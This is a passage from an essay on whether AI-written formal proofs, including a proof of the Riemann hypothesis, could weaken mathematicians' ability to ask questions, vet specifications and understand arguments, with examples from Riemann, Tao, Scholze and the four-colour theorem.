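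The argument against stopping at a checked result is that people may lose the ability to ask good questions. Riemann arrived at his hypothesis while working out how the zeros of the zeta function determine the number of primes. With only a machine that confirmed statements, he would have had no reason to ask about those zeros. Tao made a related argument in an October 2026 lecture, before the Riemann proof. He called open problems "lighthouses" that guide people as they explore mathematics, and said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach them more than the final solution. If AI reaches the solution too quickly, people may never explore the other routes.

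They could also lose the ability to judge specifications. Experts were able to vet Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis because they had spent years working with the zeta function. A checker can't replace this knowledge because it takes the definition as given. If fewer people study proofs closely, fewer will notice when a formal definition leaves out a necessary condition.

Formalising a proof by hand used to help people understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem of his because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for the argument, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. The people who formalised it had to take the argument apart, and Scholze said he came to understand it better himself. When Claude writes the formal proof, people get the same assurance without doing this work.

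It is too early to know whether mathematicians will lose these abilities, since AI has been solving major problems for only a few months. The four-colour theorem is a mildly reassuring precedent, because people kept asking new questions about colouring after accepting a proof they couldn't survey, although Appel and Haken did understand their own strategy. The rush to explain the Riemann proof also suggests that mathematicians are not content with knowing that a proof has passed a check. However, the people writing the explanations learned number theory before AI could do it for them, so they don't show what the next generation will do. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had already solved entire research programmes, leaving young researchers little time to adapt.
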